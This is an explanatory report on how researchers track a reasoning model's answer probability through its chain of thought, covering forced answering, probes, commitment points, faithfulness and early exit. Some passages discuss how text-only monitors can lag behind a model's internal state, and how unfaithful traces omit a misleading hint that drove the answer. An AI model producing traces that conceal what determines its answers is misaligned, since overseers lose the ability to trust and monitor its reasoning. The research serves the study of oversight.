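# When a reasoning model settles on its answer: measuring answer probability through a reasoning trace

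## What does it mean for a model to settle on an answer?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. On a hard problem, the working can run to thousands of words, and the model often lists possibilities, tries a calculation, rechecks the result and starts again. Researchers who study this text ask when the answer stops changing and what the rest of the working does. To find out, they track the probability of each possible answer from the beginning of the working to its end.

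### Tokens, traces and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" coming next rises to 0.77. The model generates all its text this way, so every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

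The same probabilities show which answer a model favours before it has written one. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence as positive or negative by placing it in an unfinished statement about its sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. An experimenter can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D in the same way for a multiple-choice question.

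A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, then a marker that closes the trace, then the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which many of the experiments use, puts its trace between an opening and a closing tag. The gpt-oss models write their trace to an "analysis" channel and their answer to a "final" channel, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains. Experimenters can insert the closing marker at any point in the trace to make the model answer early. Studies divide the trace into steps, which are sentences in some studies and paragraphs in others. A prefix is the part of the trace from its start up to a chosen step.

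The model does a great deal of arithmetic that never appears in the text. For each token, it passes a vector, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the vector into a new one. According to the textbook's chapter on *Transformers*, the type of network in question, the stack has 12 to 96 layers or more. A last component converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them.

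Commercial models rarely allow this. OpenAI provides only summaries of its hosted models' reasoning traces, not the raw traces, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Nearly all the experiments therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and it remains uncertain how far their results apply to the strongest commercial systems.

### Two traces from one model

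In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They had also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". From the first step of the trace, the probe gave option B, the correct answer, a probability of more than 90%. Its estimate did not change as the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and then went through all four options three times.

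The same model behaved differently on a question that asked what a certain print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe at first predicted B, which would be correct in Python 2. The probe's confidence in B reached 90% after the model had gone through each option. At step 38 the model considered what had changed in Python 3 and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction moved to C.

Boppana and colleagues call the first trace performative and the second genuine. "Performative" could suggest deception, but in *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company that led the work, the researchers write that they do not mean to ascribe deception to models. The two traces looked alike shortly before step 38, when the probe gave B a probability of about 90% in both. Only the later steps of the Python trace showed that B was provisional.

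Probes are one of three ways to follow an answer through a trace. Another is forced answering, which goes back to experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023). It cuts the trace at a prefix and makes the same model answer immediately. This gives the model's current answer, which may differ from the eventual answer it reaches when it finishes its own trace. The third method, step scores, compares neighbouring prefixes. For example, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the model's confidence in its answer before a sentence from its confidence after it.

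Forced answering at every step produces a sequence of current answers, A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, called the answer trajectory, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answer changes from C to B and straight back to C, then some steps later changes to D and stays there. The paper treats the brief change to B as noise and the change to D as a real switch. The commitment point is the step from which the current answer no longer changes, though studies define it in different ways. The steps after it are called post-commitment steps.

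To test how much of this a reader could learn from the text, Boppana and colleagues gave each prefix to a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to infer which option the first model would choose. They told this text-only monitor not to solve the question itself, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, to look for phrases that lean towards or away from an option, and to reply "N/A" if it found none. They then measured performativity, informally, as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and the probe or forced answer at the same point. Part of that gap follows from the instructions, because a monitor that must abstain while the model is still listing options will be less accurate than a probe that always names a letter. The gap therefore compares the probe or forced answer with what the text openly discloses, rather than with what a reader more willing to guess might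 have inferred.

### Extractable, decided, without effect

Papers on this subject tend not to distinguish between three claims: that the answer can be extracted at some point in the trace, that the model has decided on it by then, and that the text written afterwards has no effect. Datta and colleagues describe models as deciding and explaining in their title, but their experiments showed that forced answering gave the same option at every prefix, including the empty one, for about half of the multiple-choice questions. That would happen if the model fixed its choice before the first sentence and then wrote a justification, but also if it began with a guess, checked it properly and found it correct.

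An answer is extractable at a prefix if some procedure applied there recovers the eventual answer more often than guessing would. Forced answering and probes can both provide evidence of extractability. Failing to recover the answer is weaker evidence than succeeding, because a badly trained probe can miss information that the activations contain.

Calling the current answer decided adds the claim that the model would keep it whatever it goes on to write. The Python question shows that a confident reading at one moment cannot establish this. A more direct test is to let the model continue many times from the same prefix and count how often it ends with the current answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separately defines the probability that the answer elicited now is correct and the probability that the final answer will be correct. The two are guaranteed to be equal only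 when the trace ends.

Even when an answer is stable, a probe may not have found what keeps it stable inside the model. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that the activations just before a model names an option must already encode that name, so a probe may be detecting the next word rather than a conclusion. They argue that showing a decision state exists requires intervening on the activations with validated tools, and they report that their own attempt did not pass its checks. In the simpler case of addition, Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read from a model's activations whether a column had a carry coming in, but altering that information did not reliably change the sum as a different carry should have.

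Cutting the trace short cannot establish the stronger claim that later text has no effect. If a model gives the same answer when stopped at step 20 as it gives after step 60, it did not need the forty steps in between to reach that answer. But it takes those steps in as input before it answers, and different steps might have led it to a different answer. Testing this requires changing the later text, which Scalena and colleagues did with gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics problems. They randomly altered numbers on either side of the sentence that had most raised the model's confidence. When they altered half of the numbers after that sentence, the original answer survived in 72% of runs. When they kept only the text up to that sentence and altered half of the numbers there, it survived in 27%, so the earlier text clearly matters more. They conclude that the later steps have little to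 no impact, which is hard to reconcile with the answer changing in 28% of runs when those steps were altered.

Reasoning text can also shift answer probabilities without changing the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports on a model that answers questions about future events. On 67% of test questions, the answer it gave when forced to respond straight after the question matched its most frequent answer after free reasoning. But on two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate, a change that would be missed by looking only at which answer was most likely.

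For these reasons, "post-commitment" is a safer description than "post-hoc" for a sentence that comes after the commitment point. The sentence may be a post-hoc justification, or it may be a check that could have failed. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, use "post-hoc reasoning" only when something has determined the answer before the trace begins, and they look for both causal and predictive evidence of it.

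### Faithfulness and the uses of a trace

Much of the interest in this timing comes from a wider debate about whether traces are faithful, meaning that they give a true account of how the model reached its answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) distinguish three kinds of faithfulness. A trace lacks temporal faithfulness if the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. Causal faithfulness requires that the visible steps caused the model's internal computation, and logical faithfulness requires that the written premises entail the answer. For example, a valid proof followed by a long restatement fails only the temporal test, which a short, invalid proof can pass.

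*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that illustrates the logical kind. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 may wrongly calculate the hypotenuse as 16, then a few lines later add up the sides using the correct value of 13. The final answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it, so some computation outside the text must have supplied the 13.

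For the causal kind, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when the question influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when the question influences the answer directly, bypassing the trace. In the paper's example, the question contains a misleading hint, and the model changes its answer to match while the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. An answer trajectory could look ordinary in such a case.

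How much of this matters depends on what someone wants from the trace. Cutting costs is the least demanding goal. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though customers cannot see them, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In the sample usage record in its guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. An operator can save money through early exit, which means stopping the trace before the model would end it. For that purpose, the current answer has to be about as good as the eventual one, but it doesn't matter whether the skipped text would have justified the answer or honestly checked it.

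Developers hope to oversee models by reading their traces to catch bad intentions or flawed logic, often with a second model as the reader. This works only if the text shows what the model is leaning towards in time for someone to act. Boppana and colleagues warn that when an answer is available internally well before the text reveals it, a monitor that reads only the text may lag behind the model or misrepresent its state. On the harder questions they tested, the monitor and the probe improved more closely together, so the text is a better guide there.

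Explanation is the most demanding use of a trace. A doctor who reads one to learn why a system recommended a treatment needs it to be causally faithful, and an early commitment point neither proves nor rules out that it is. Many researchers already assume that traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and used GPT-4o to classify what each claimed about it. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 14 of 35. That sample is small and a model did the classifying, but the share is high for a field where a wrong explanation can harm a patient.

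## How does forced answering work, and what distorts it?

Forced answering began as a test of whether a model's written explanation affected its answer. In 2023, before reasoning models came into use, Lanham, Chen and colleagues prompted a 175-billion-parameter chat model to work through multiple-choice questions step by step (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). They sampled 100 explanations per question, averaging about four sentences each, and cut each one off before the first sentence and after every sentence. At each cut, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after the full explanation.

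Plotting the share of matching answers against the share of the explanation supplied gives a curve. The area above it is close to 0 when cutting the explanation short hardly affects the answer, because the curve stays near the top of the graph. The area is larger when the answer depends on later sentences.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) |
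|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science, harder) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science, easier) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

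How often the explanation changes the answer is only loosely related to how much it improves accuracy. On LogiQA it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Lanham and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. But on ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time without an explanation, which left little room for even a faithful explanation to change the answer.

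They also compared models of different sizes, checking only whether the answer given with no explanation differed from the answer given with the full explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six, it changed its answer more often than models of every other size, including smaller ones. In a separate test on addition problems, larger models changed their answers less, and models of any given size changed their answers less on easier sums. The researchers concluded that reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow more capable, but the results fit equally well with the simpler interpretation that a capable model often doesn't need the explanation.

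The smallest models may also have a low rate of change because they cannot solve the questions. A model that cannot solve a question may favour the letter A whatever the options are, and it will then give the same answer with and without an explanation. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models and corrected for this. They asked each question twice without an explanation, shuffling the options in between, and divided the original score by how often the model kept the same letter. The correction removed much of the smaller, weaker models' apparent insensitivity to the explanation. In the Llama 2 family, the larger models still changed their answers less.

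But the corrected score was correlated with accuracy (R² = 0.74), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures faithfulness at all. Some of that correlation comes from how the score is calculated. When the options are reordered, an accurate model still picks the right one, now under a different letter, which makes the divisor small and the corrected score large.

### The procedure today

With a reasoning model, the experimenter interrupts the reasoning trace instead of asking a follow-up question. The usual procedure for a multiple-choice question has five stages.

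1. Let the model finish its trace and answer, record the eventual answer, and split the trace into steps. Datta and colleagues split it into sentences, and Boppana and colleagues into paragraphs.
2. Take a prefix and append the marker that closes the trace, followed by an answer prefix, which is the start of an answer with the choice left out. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues used an opening brace, the word "answer", a colon and an opening quotation mark, so that the natural next token is a letter.
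3. Run the model once on this text and read its raw score, or logit, for each letter.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the options.
5. Repeat for every prefix, including the empty one.

If z(a) is the logit for option a, the fourth stage computes

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + exp(z(D))].

This is the same as taking the model's ordinary next-token probabilities for the four letters and dividing each by their sum. The division excludes everything else the model might have written next, such as a word or a line break.

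Forced answering takes little compute because the model generates no new reasoning. For the forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a forced answer straight after the question took 50 to 70 times less compute than a freely reasoned one. Forced answering measures what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning at a given point, whereas *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates the continuation distribution by letting the model go on reasoning many times from the same prefix.

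Studies use different prompts to force an answer. *STEP* (2026) appends only the words "Final Answer:" to the truncated reasoning. Boppana and colleagues chose the prompts that most often made the model answer immediately with one of the four letters. They recorded a letter's logit only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens, so a very unlikely option may have no recorded value.

### Numbers, tools, search queries and code

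Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the answer is a letter, which fits into one token. For numerical answers, Datta and colleagues tell the model to put its result inside a LaTeX box, and they end the answer prefix just inside the box. They take the most likely next token as the model's current answer, and they keep only questions whose correct answer is a single token.

That restriction matters because different answers can share a first token. If the software splits 125 into "12" and "5", then 12 and 125 have the same first token, and −3 and −7 both begin with a minus sign. Datta and colleagues' rule covers only the correct answer, but a model may pass through longer wrong answers on the way to it. The trajectory would not show a change from −3 to −7.

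An experimenter can avoid the problem by letting the model write out the whole answer, but this takes more computation and makes it less obvious how to measure confidence. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, allowed up to 30 tokens for trial answers on one mathematics benchmark and averaged the token probabilities. They used the arithmetic mean for some models and the geometric mean for Qwen3, which tends to be overconfident. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the arithmetic mean is about 0.75 and the geometric mean about 0.70. The model's probability of writing that exact answer is the product, about 0.50, so a threshold on either mean is more lenient than the same threshold on the probability of the whole answer.

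Sampling is another way to handle long answers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) closes the trace at a chosen point, draws several short answers and uses the share that are correct as the estimate. With ten draws, an answer with a true probability of 0.40 will often be estimated at 0.30 or 0.50.

Models can also call tools, which are external programs, by writing a request in a fixed format. Datta and colleagues gave the model a list of tools that take no arguments, then wrote the start of its request, stopping just before the tool's name. Here too, a single token may not be enough to identify the model's choice, since names like "search_flights" and "search_hotels" begin the same way.

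For web searches, the answer is the query itself. The model writes a full query at each prefix, and a second model turns each query into a vector. Two queries count as the same answer if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.9. Datta and colleagues never run the searches, so they don't check whether similar queries return similar documents. The threshold can also hide gradual change, because the last query may have little in common with the first even if every neighbouring pair scores at least 0.9.

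Forced answering would be even harder with code, because two programs can differ in every line and still do the same thing. An experimenter would have to let the model write the program at each prefix, then compare the programs' outputs on a set of test inputs to judge whether the model had changed its solution.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a trace of five steps, and its eventual answer is B. Forced answering at each prefix gives these invented probabilities:

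| After step | A | B | C | D | Current answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | B |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | B |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | B |

The current answer changes once, between steps 2 and 3, so the commitment point is step 3. The current answer differs from the eventual one at the first three prefixes and matches it at the last three. Joining those six points with straight lines leaves half of the graph above the curve, so Lanham and colleagues' score for this single trace would be 0.5.

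The letters alone don't show how each step changes the probabilities. Step 1 has no effect on any of them. Step 2 moves the model away from its eventual answer, B, whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while A's rises. The model is far less sure of B at step 3 than at step 5, although the last column is the same for both. A's early lead may have nothing to do with the content of option A. An experimenter could test this by shuffling the options, as Bentham and colleagues did, and checking whether the 0.40 follows the content or stays with the letter.

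### Changes that come from the measurement

In real trajectories, the answer often changes briefly and then changes back. Datta and colleagues call a change that reverses within three steps a transient flip, and they report about three per trace. Averages for individual models range from 1.0 to 2.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 3.4 to 5.8 on numerical ones. When two options are close, a small shift in probability can change the answer. At step 0 in the example, moving slightly more than 0.05 from A to B would be enough.

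A late flip moves the commitment point later. If the answer in the example had gone back to A at step 4 only, the last change would have come at step 5 instead of step 3. To prevent this, Datta and colleagues use a rule they call hold-for-k, which changes the recorded answer only after a new answer has appeared k times in a row. This smoothing reduced the average number of changes on numerical questions from about eight to about two.

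The rule uses only current and past steps, so it can run while the model is still writing, but it registers every real change k − 1 steps late. With k set to 3, the example's switch to B registers only at step 5. With the extra flip at step 4, B would never appear three times in a row, and the smoothed trajectory would end on A, the wrong answer. The rule also can't distinguish noise from a real reconsideration that lasted two sentences.

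Some flips may come from the last sentence before the cut. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model given the same reasoning steps answered correctly 17% of the time with no closing sentence and 57% of the time with a closing sentence that stated the right answer. When the closing sentence stated a wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 62% of trials. The researchers inserted those sentences, but a reasoning model often writes similar ones while trying out an option. If the trace is cut right after such a sentence, the model may answer with the option it names.

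A related check is to search the prefix for the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) records how often a truncated trace already contains the correct answer. If it does, the model may have just copied its forced answer from the trace; otherwise, a correct forced answer must have come from computation not yet written there. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, most of the improvement at early and middle cuts came from traces that did not yet contain the answer.

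Sampling can also make forced answers change when the model's probabilities have not. Boppana and colleagues read forced answers greedily, at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most likely token. Datta and colleagues use a temperature of 0.6, which allows less likely tokens but favours likely ones more than the raw probabilities do. In the example, the probabilities are identical at steps 0 and 1, so a greedy reading gives A both times, but two answers sampled at 0.6 would differ about 64% of the time. Datta and colleagues avoid this problem for letters and single-token numbers by recording the most likely token. They do sample their search queries, so some of the variation between those may be chance.

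Forced answering has a further problem with small models. Boppana and colleagues compared it with probes on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using questions from MMLU-Redux. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, probes predicted the eventual answer more accurately than forced answering did. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the two methods were similar in the first half of the trace, but forced answering became less accurate in the second half, when the model had more of its own reasoning to draw on.

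Boppana and colleagues suspect that an abrupt ending puts a small model in a position it would never have reached by itself. They also suggest that, late in the trace, the model may answer from whatever calculation it was in the middle of. The probes were trained on the task, which makes the comparison a little unfair to forced answering. Even so, a wrong forced answer from a small model is poor evidence that the information was missing. The full DeepSeek-R1 did not show this weakness. Early in its traces, when the two methods disagreed, the forced answer was right more often than the probe.

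### When the model keeps reasoning

All of this assumes that the closing marker makes the model stop reasoning and answer. Koh and colleagues (September 2026) tested that assumption on four models, using 2,087 problems from four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. They used two existing early-exit methods to choose where to stop. DEER gets a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR gets a trial answer every 256 tokens and stops once three in a row agree. The researchers inserted the closing marker at the chosen point, let the model write freely, and counted how often it wrote another closing marker itself.

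A second marker suggests that the model continued as if the trace were still open. The table shows how often this marker appeared, averaged over the five benchmarks, and the rate when the researchers gave the model an empty trace.

| Model | DEER (%) | DynaSoR (%) | Empty trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
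| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 | 60.3 |

The averages in the table include traces that the model ended by itself, and in those it never wrote a second marker. Among traces that the methods cut short, the rates for R1-Distill-14B rise to 22% with DEER and 43% with DynaSoR, and those for QwQ-32B rise to 46% with DEER and 25% with DynaSoR. Model size cannot fully explain the differences, since the two models with 14 billion parameters behave very differently. Koh and colleagues suggest that training also matters.

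The rate also depends on how much of the trace is missing. For R1-Distill-14B on the MATH benchmark, with DEER choosing the stopping point, the rate was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when the cut removed more than nine-tenths. This matters for forced answering because it cuts every trace near the beginning as well as near the end. It also stops the model in the middle of calculations, while early-exit methods stop only where the model already appears confident. On MATH, when the trial answer at DEER's stopping point was wrong, QwQ-32B wrote a second marker 77% of the time.

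The text before the second marker looks like the reasoning that the cut removed. On AIME competition problems, R1-Distill-14B typically wrote about 4,700 tokens between the inserted marker and its own, using "Wait" 22 times, and then an answer of about 460 tokens with no "Wait". Across 168 such cases, the length of the text before the second marker correlated with the amount of reasoning removed (0.67), and the length of the text after it correlated with the length of the model's normal answer to the same problem (0.71). Counting second markers misses answers that contained "Wait" and ended without another marker, but these made up at most 4.3% of the problems for any model and method.

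Koh and colleagues then looked for a cause in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when a transformer produces a new one. They suspected that the inserted marker was receiving too little weight, so they added a constant to its attention score for every later token, in every layer, and changed nothing else. Adding 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token's by about 55.

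With that change, R1-Distill-14B's rate under DEER fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and its average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Boosting the start-of-trace marker or a token ten places before the cut produced no clear reduction, and boosting the token immediately before the marker made the problem worse. This is good evidence that attention to the marker itself affects whether the model stops. QwQ-32B's rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model writes a second marker 60% of the time even after an empty trace, and Koh and colleagues attribute much of its behaviour to a habit learned in training.

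The continued reasoning was often useful. On the 99 MATH problems where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning, the attention boost lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%. On 44 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 68%. A study that inserts the marker, lets the model write without a length limit and takes the last boxed answer will therefore attribute to the prefix answers that the model worked out afterwards, and will place commitment points too early.

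Simpler changes to the text worked about as well as the boost. Adding a second copy of the marker reduced R1-Distill-14B's rate to 4.4%, and adding a phrase that announces the answer just before the marker reduced it to 0.1%. So the wording around the cut can determine whether the model answers at all. Forbidding the model to write a second marker stopped the marker from reappearing but didn't stop the underlying behaviour. Answers grew to 2,189 tokens on average, and accuracy fell by about four points.

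Telling a model not to reason is no more dependable. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the thinking mode of several models and examined what they wrote before their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on these questions and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Models complied more often when the question listed possible answers. Lei and colleagues did not interrupt traces midway, but multiple-choice questions are probably the safest format for forced answering too.

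### What a single token leaves open

Boppana and colleagues read one token after the answer prefix, and Datta and colleagues do the same for letters and numbers. Each reading reflects the prefix plus one short run of the model. The model has no room to write thousands more words, so the hidden continuation that Koh and colleagues found cannot affect the result.

The model may not have switched to answering at that moment. One of Koh and colleagues' controls placed an empty answer box directly after the marker, much as an answer prefix does. R1-Distill-14B still wrote a second marker 1.6% of the time, and 5.6% with a slightly longer template. Anyone reading only the first token in the box would have recorded those cases as ordinary answers.

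The results for R1-Distill-1.5B are a stronger reason for doubt. Boosting attention to the marker raised the model's accuracy by about six points with either early-exit method and cut the length of its answers by about half or more, even though it hardly ever wrote a second marker and so, by that measure, was already switching properly. Some part of the transition must have been incomplete before the boost, and a single-token reading would have the same flaw with no visible sign of it. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from some small models, including this one, were less accurate than their probes, although they tested it on different questions.

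Normalising over the options can hide the fact that the model gave little probability to any of them. In the worked example, the probabilities after step 2 were 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The model's raw probabilities for the four letters might have been 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, with the other 0.80 on tokens that are not answers. Dividing by the total of 0.20 gives the same result as for a model that was certain to reply with a letter. An experimenter can catch this by recording the total before dividing and treating prefixes where it is low as failed measurements. A high total is only limited reassurance, because the answer prefix makes a letter the obvious next token even if the model hasn't finished reasoning.

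## Is the answer available now the one the model will reach?

To judge whether more reasoning would help, an experimenter has to compare the model's forced answer with the one it would reach if it carried on. Stop-now accuracy is the chance that the forced answer is right, and continuation accuracy is the chance that the eventual answer will be right. Zhou, Rong and Lin's *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* calls the first the "commitment" and the second the "verdict", but this report uses the plainer names to avoid confusion with the commitment point.

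Stopping gives a better answer, on average, only when the current answer is more likely to be right than the final one. Zhou and colleagues imagine two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one trace and 25% in the other, so stopping gains 25 percentage points in the first and loses 25 in the second. A forecast of the final outcome is the same for both traces, so it can't be used to decide which one to stop.

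Developers often train process reward models, which score unfinished reasoning, by sampling continuations from a prefix and recording what share end correctly. That share estimates how often the model will be correct if it continues, so even a perfect score is not enough for an operator to decide whether to stop the reasoning.

### Why a perfect forecast has no trend

Suppose that half of the continuations from a prefix would end with the right answer, and that the model next writes one of two equally likely sentences. Every continuation passes through one of these sentences, so the percentages that end correctly after each must average 50%. If 80% of continuations would end correctly after one sentence, then 20% would after the other.

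Writing c(t) for continuation accuracy after step t, the general rule is

expected value of c(t + 1), given the prefix up to step t = c(t).

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but its expected value after the next bet equals what the gambler has now. The rule applies to any fixed way of continuing, even one that tends to ruin good answers, because an exact forecast already accounts for that tendency. A steady forecast is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

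Stop-now accuracy, s(t), can have a trend, because it concerns a new answer at every step. During a long calculation it may start near 0 and climb as the model works. When the trace ends, the current answer is the eventual answer, so s becomes 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Seen from step t, the expected final value of s is therefore c(t). Subtracting the present value gives

expected change in s between step t and the end = c(t) − s(t).

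An experimenter can estimate the effect of all the reasoning that remains after a single prefix by comparing the answer the model gives when forced to answer there with the answers it reaches in a sample of continuations.

The martingale rule requires a forecast that keeps using everything in the prefix. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a signal that agrees with the outcome 80% of the time, forgets it, and then learns the outcome. After a favourable signal, the forecast is 80%, then 50%, then 0% or 100%. The fall from 80% to 50% is predictable, even though each forecast is the best possible given what the forecaster knows at the time. A probe that reads the activations at one position might lose information in this way. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to forecast the final outcome, and the probes' forecasts did move predictably, but the researchers could not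 tell from their tests whether the cause was lost information or poor training.

### What continuing does to the current answer

Zhou and colleagues compared the two quantities in R1-Distill-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and, in each trace, kept the earliest prefix of up to 2,048 tokens at which the forced answer was correct. This gave 379 prefixes, selected without regard to how the traces ended. They then sampled four continuations from each prefix, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the whole trace.

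Continuing the trace lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 prefixes, and all four lost it at three. Losses also clustered by problem. When the researchers ran eight new traces on each of 367 harder problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the traces that were right early and wrong at the end.

Some of the lost answers may reflect the token limit. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 prefixes whose original traces had ended wrong. When they forced an answer from every continuation that reached the limit, half of all continuations were right. In an earlier run, they allowed 4,096 additional tokens but counted unfinished continuations as wrong. In that run, 76% of continuations never reached an answer, and only 16% were right.

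The average loss of 3.6 points applies only to prefixes where the current answer was correct, so continuing could only keep that answer or lose it. An operator watching a trace cannot tell which prefixes these are, but can see when an answer has stopped changing, and continuing from such points tends to help.

*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, tests this on 387 questions. The researchers treated an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points worse than letting the model continue. Closing the trace and letting the model write out its answer was only 3.9 points worse than continuing, probably because the model could do more working as it wrote.

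The difference was much larger in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026), which accepted an answer once three readings, taken 64 tokens apart, agreed. The paper covers 684 traces from two models on three mathematics benchmarks. Half of the traces produced such an agreement within the first tenth of their length. The agreed answer was right 27.5% of the time, while the same traces were right 85.2% of the time when run to completion. On one problem, a model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

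Mo and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required 12 agreeing readings. It stopped 216 traces at an answer that the model later changed. The model went from a wrong answer to the right one in 155 of these traces, from the right answer to a wrong one in 16, and from one wrong answer to another in 45.

Many of the early answers depended on how the model was asked for them. Mo and colleagues asked for an answer in two different wordings after the same prefixes. The two replies differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace, compared with 16% near the end. Stop-now accuracy is therefore specific to both the prefix and the way of asking. When Zhou and colleagues closed 160 unfinished traces without adding the start of an answer, the model gave no boxed answer within 220 tokens in 69% of cases. When it did give one, that answer and the forced answer were either both right or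 both wrong 86% of the time.

Reasoning can also add little accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forecasting model was only 1.9 points more accurate when it reasoned freely than when it was forced to answer straight after the question, and the advantage shrank on questions unlike those in its training. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's candidates, and more reasoning cannot supply a fact about the world that the model lacks, though it can correct a mistake in arithmetic.

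### A wrong hint in the middle of the trace

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the two quantities differ. At 90 of the prefixes that held a correct answer, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error, recheck its work and arrive at a specific wrong answer. For 60 problems, they used the wrong answer the model had given most often in other runs, and for the other 30, they used the correct answer plus one.

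| | Right (%) | Gives the inserted wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer straight after the hint | 32.2 | 64.4 |
| Eventual answer after continuing from the hint | 93.6 | 5.0 |
| Eventual answer from the same prefixes without the hint | 94.4 | – |

The hint changed most of the forced answers, but when the model continued reasoning, it nearly always reached the answer it would have given without the hint. An experimenter with only the forced answers would conclude that the model had settled on a different answer, and one with only the continuations would miss the hint's temporary effect.

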